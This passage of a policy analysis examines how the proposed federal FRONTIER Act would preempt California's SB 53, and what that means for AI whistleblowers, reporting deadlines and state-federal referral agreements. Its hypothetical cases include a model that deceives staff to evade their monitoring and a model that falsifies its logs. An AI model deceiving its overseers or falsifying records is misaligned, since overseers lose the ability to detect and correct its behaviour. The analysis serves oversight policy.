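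The sponsors narrowed the ban over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases. But they also removed its end date and the June draft's whistleblower protections, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the draft's "best-thought-out provision". Those protections would have covered the whole industry. In one respect, the June draft would have been better for the engineer, because it would have given her permanent federal protection in exchange for a temporary limit on state law.

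Trahan's updated version would turn the ban into a federal minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more than the bill does, but the bill would override weaker ones.

### If the state duty disappears, what can an employee report?

SB 53 protects covered employees who report violations of its transparency rules. If federal law displaces those rules, employees no longer have a state violation to report. What they can still report depends on whether a federal duty has replaced the state one.

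Suppose a model at a San Francisco developer deceives staff to evade their monitoring, outside any test and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a critical safety incident under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, even if nobody is hurt. The company hides it. Twenty days later, an engineer who maintains the test servers finds out. The engineer is probably not a covered employee.

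| | Today | Just after the FRONTIER Act passes | Once the federal reporting channel opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's duty | Report to California within 15 days | Possibly none that anyone can enforce | Report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours |
| What the engineer can report | A violation of SB 53 | A danger, but perhaps no violation | A violation of the FRONTIER Act |
| What protects her job | California's general whistleblower statute | Nothing clear | California's general whistleblower statute |
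| Who can seek a penalty | The state attorney general, up to $1 million | Possibly nobody | The US attorney general or a state that has opted in, up to $1 million a day |

California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of both federal and state violations, and the bill leaves general laws in place, so the engineer would keep her protection. The company would face a shorter deadline and a larger penalty.

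The middle column comes from a gap in the bill's timing. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to open the reporting channel, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their reporting rules that day, while the federal channel might not open until 28 August and federal framework duties might not begin until March 2028.

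A one-sentence provision could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. Without it, an employee who saw her company ignore its safety framework in 2027 might have no violation to report under state or federal law.

Some state duties would have no full federal replacement even later. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill bans only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in its report on a new or substantially modified model. An employee whose company lied at a press conference would have to argue that the company had broken some other law, such as California's ban on unfair business practices.

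Some companies would also meet SB 53's definition of a large developer but not the FRONTIER Act's. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would have to follow a published framework under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act. Its employees would lose the right to report violations of that framework, because the company would no longer need one.

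#### Reports of danger

Covered employees are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk and nobody has broken a law. That protection would probably survive, because Section 9 covers what developers disclose, how outsiders audit them and which incidents developers report, but does not mention how developers treat their employees.

SB 53's whistleblower rules target AI developers, so a company could correctly argue that they are not among the general laws the bill preserves. That matters only if the rules fall into one of the three areas. Congress could avoid years of litigation by adding whistleblower protection to the list of what states may still regulate. *Congress moves at tech pace* goes further, proposing that Congress restore the June draft's whistleblower rules to the bill, which would also protect employees in states that have no such law.

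The FRONTIER Act's public channel takes reports only of critical safety incidents. An engineer could use it to report an incident her company had hidden, but it offers no obvious place to report a company that skipped a test its framework requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore slightly overstates the problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

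#### A federal minimum would help, but only for stricter rules

Under Trahan's update, the federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline because the state's is weaker. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that its November report recommends, that deadline should remain in force.

Other comparisons are harder, because SB 53's ban on false statements is broader than the bill's but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrower. The ban would survive if a court compared the laws rule by rule, but the outcome would be uncertain if the court compared them as a whole. In workplace safety, the federal agency reviews a state's plan before approving it, so companies usually know which rules apply. An AI law would need a similar procedure, or employees would not learn which rules applied until after they sued.

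### One national system or many?

A single federal office could notice patterns that individual states would miss. If one engineer tells California that a model falsified its logs, and another tells New York the same about a different company's model, neither state knows that the problem affects more than one company. Congress could solve this by having every report sent to the same place, without abolishing any state duty.

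The industry's main argument is about cost. Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, argued at a 1 December panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, Keith reports. Representative Jay Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

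His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate is also a poor guide to frontier AI laws, because it covers state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 in 2025, but very few were about catastrophic risk, and those few mostly burden companies that can afford the extra reporting.

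A better version of the cost argument is that three sets of forms with different deadlines would distract the people who understand the model from containing a serious incident. Accepted compliance solves that problem because the company could file one federal report, which the federal office would copy to the states.

One argument for state action is that states have already acted. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while Congress passed none, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Lau and colleagues expect states may keep moving faster than Congress. In November, Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

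States can also respond sooner when the technology changes. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year ban, warning that companies would use it in court against state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His Utah bill suggests a compromise because it would protect employees who disclose problems, which a state can do without dictating how models are built.

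Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to complain about different standards, and employees would lose nothing. For an engineer, the best combination would be a federal minimum, a single federal report that satisfies every state, state attorneys general who can enforce the federal law, and state whistleblower protections that stay in place.

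### What a referral agreement would need

SB 53 already lets California officials send whistleblowers' reports to a federal agency. The state and the agency could start sharing reports without waiting for Congress, and they could sign an agreement on how to handle them.

Nuclear regulation offers a model. Most states now license many users of radioactive material, such as hospitals, in place of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When someone tells the Commission about a problem at one of these licensees, it can refer the concern to the state, and it asks for the person's permission before passing on their name. The Commission also periodically reviews how well each state handles such concerns.

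#### Confidentiality

An AI agreement should likewise require the whistleblower's consent before anyone shares her identity, since SB 53 does not. Removing her name may not be enough. If only four people had access to a test log, an agency could nearly reveal the source to the company by asking for that log. The agreement should require the agency to check with the state before it contacts the company. The agency could then ask for all the logs from that month, so that the request doesn't single anyone out.

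The agreement could not override the Freedom of Information Act. Until Congress adds an exemption for AI whistleblowers' reports, California could send the sensitive details to the FBI, where the protection for confidential sources is strongest, and give CAISI only the technical facts it needs.

#### Follow-up questions

The federal agency will usually have questions, and answering them could create a new risk for the whistleblower. SB 53 clearly protects what she tells California's attorney general, but it may not protect her answers to CAISI, which might not count as "a federal authority". The state could avoid this problem by relaying the questions itself, so that her answers go to the state attorney general.

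#### Classified material

Some reports will contain classified information that state officials aren't allowed to see, for instance if the whistleblower works on a Pentagon contract. Sending such a report to the state's ordinary hotline could be a crime. The hotline should warn callers about this before they give any details, and direct those with classified information to a federal official with the right clearance.

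Secrecy can also keep federal findings from reaching the state. If the National Security Agency tested the model after a tip from California, the results would probably be classified. Federal agencies can already give state officials security clearances, so the agreement should name a few California officials to clear in advance. Other state officials would need at least an unclassified answer about whether the danger was real and whether anyone was dealing with it.

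#### A duty to reply

Without a deadline, an agency can use a referral to get rid of a difficult report. The EU's rules allow seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, which is too slow for an emergency. If an OpenAI employee had warned California on 27 June 2026, an acknowledgement after seven days would have left only three days before the hacking tests resumed.

An agreement could instead give the state one day to forward an urgent report and the federal agency two more days to answer. In the OpenAI case, California would have had its answer by 30 June, with a week left to alert likely victims or demand documents from the company. The federal agency should have to reply even if it decides to do nothing, so that the state knows when it must act alone. The state should also tell the whistleblower about the reply. Otherwise she might assume that nobody had read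 her report and take it to a journalist, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

The agreement should let the state keep working while it waits. Federal investigators will sometimes have good reason to ask for a pause, such as a planned search, but they should have to ask in writing and give an end date.

The Justice Department would be an awkward partner because it oversees the FBI but also runs the task force that challenges state AI laws. California might find it easier to start with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which can warn a hospital about an attack without taking a side in the dispute over those laws.
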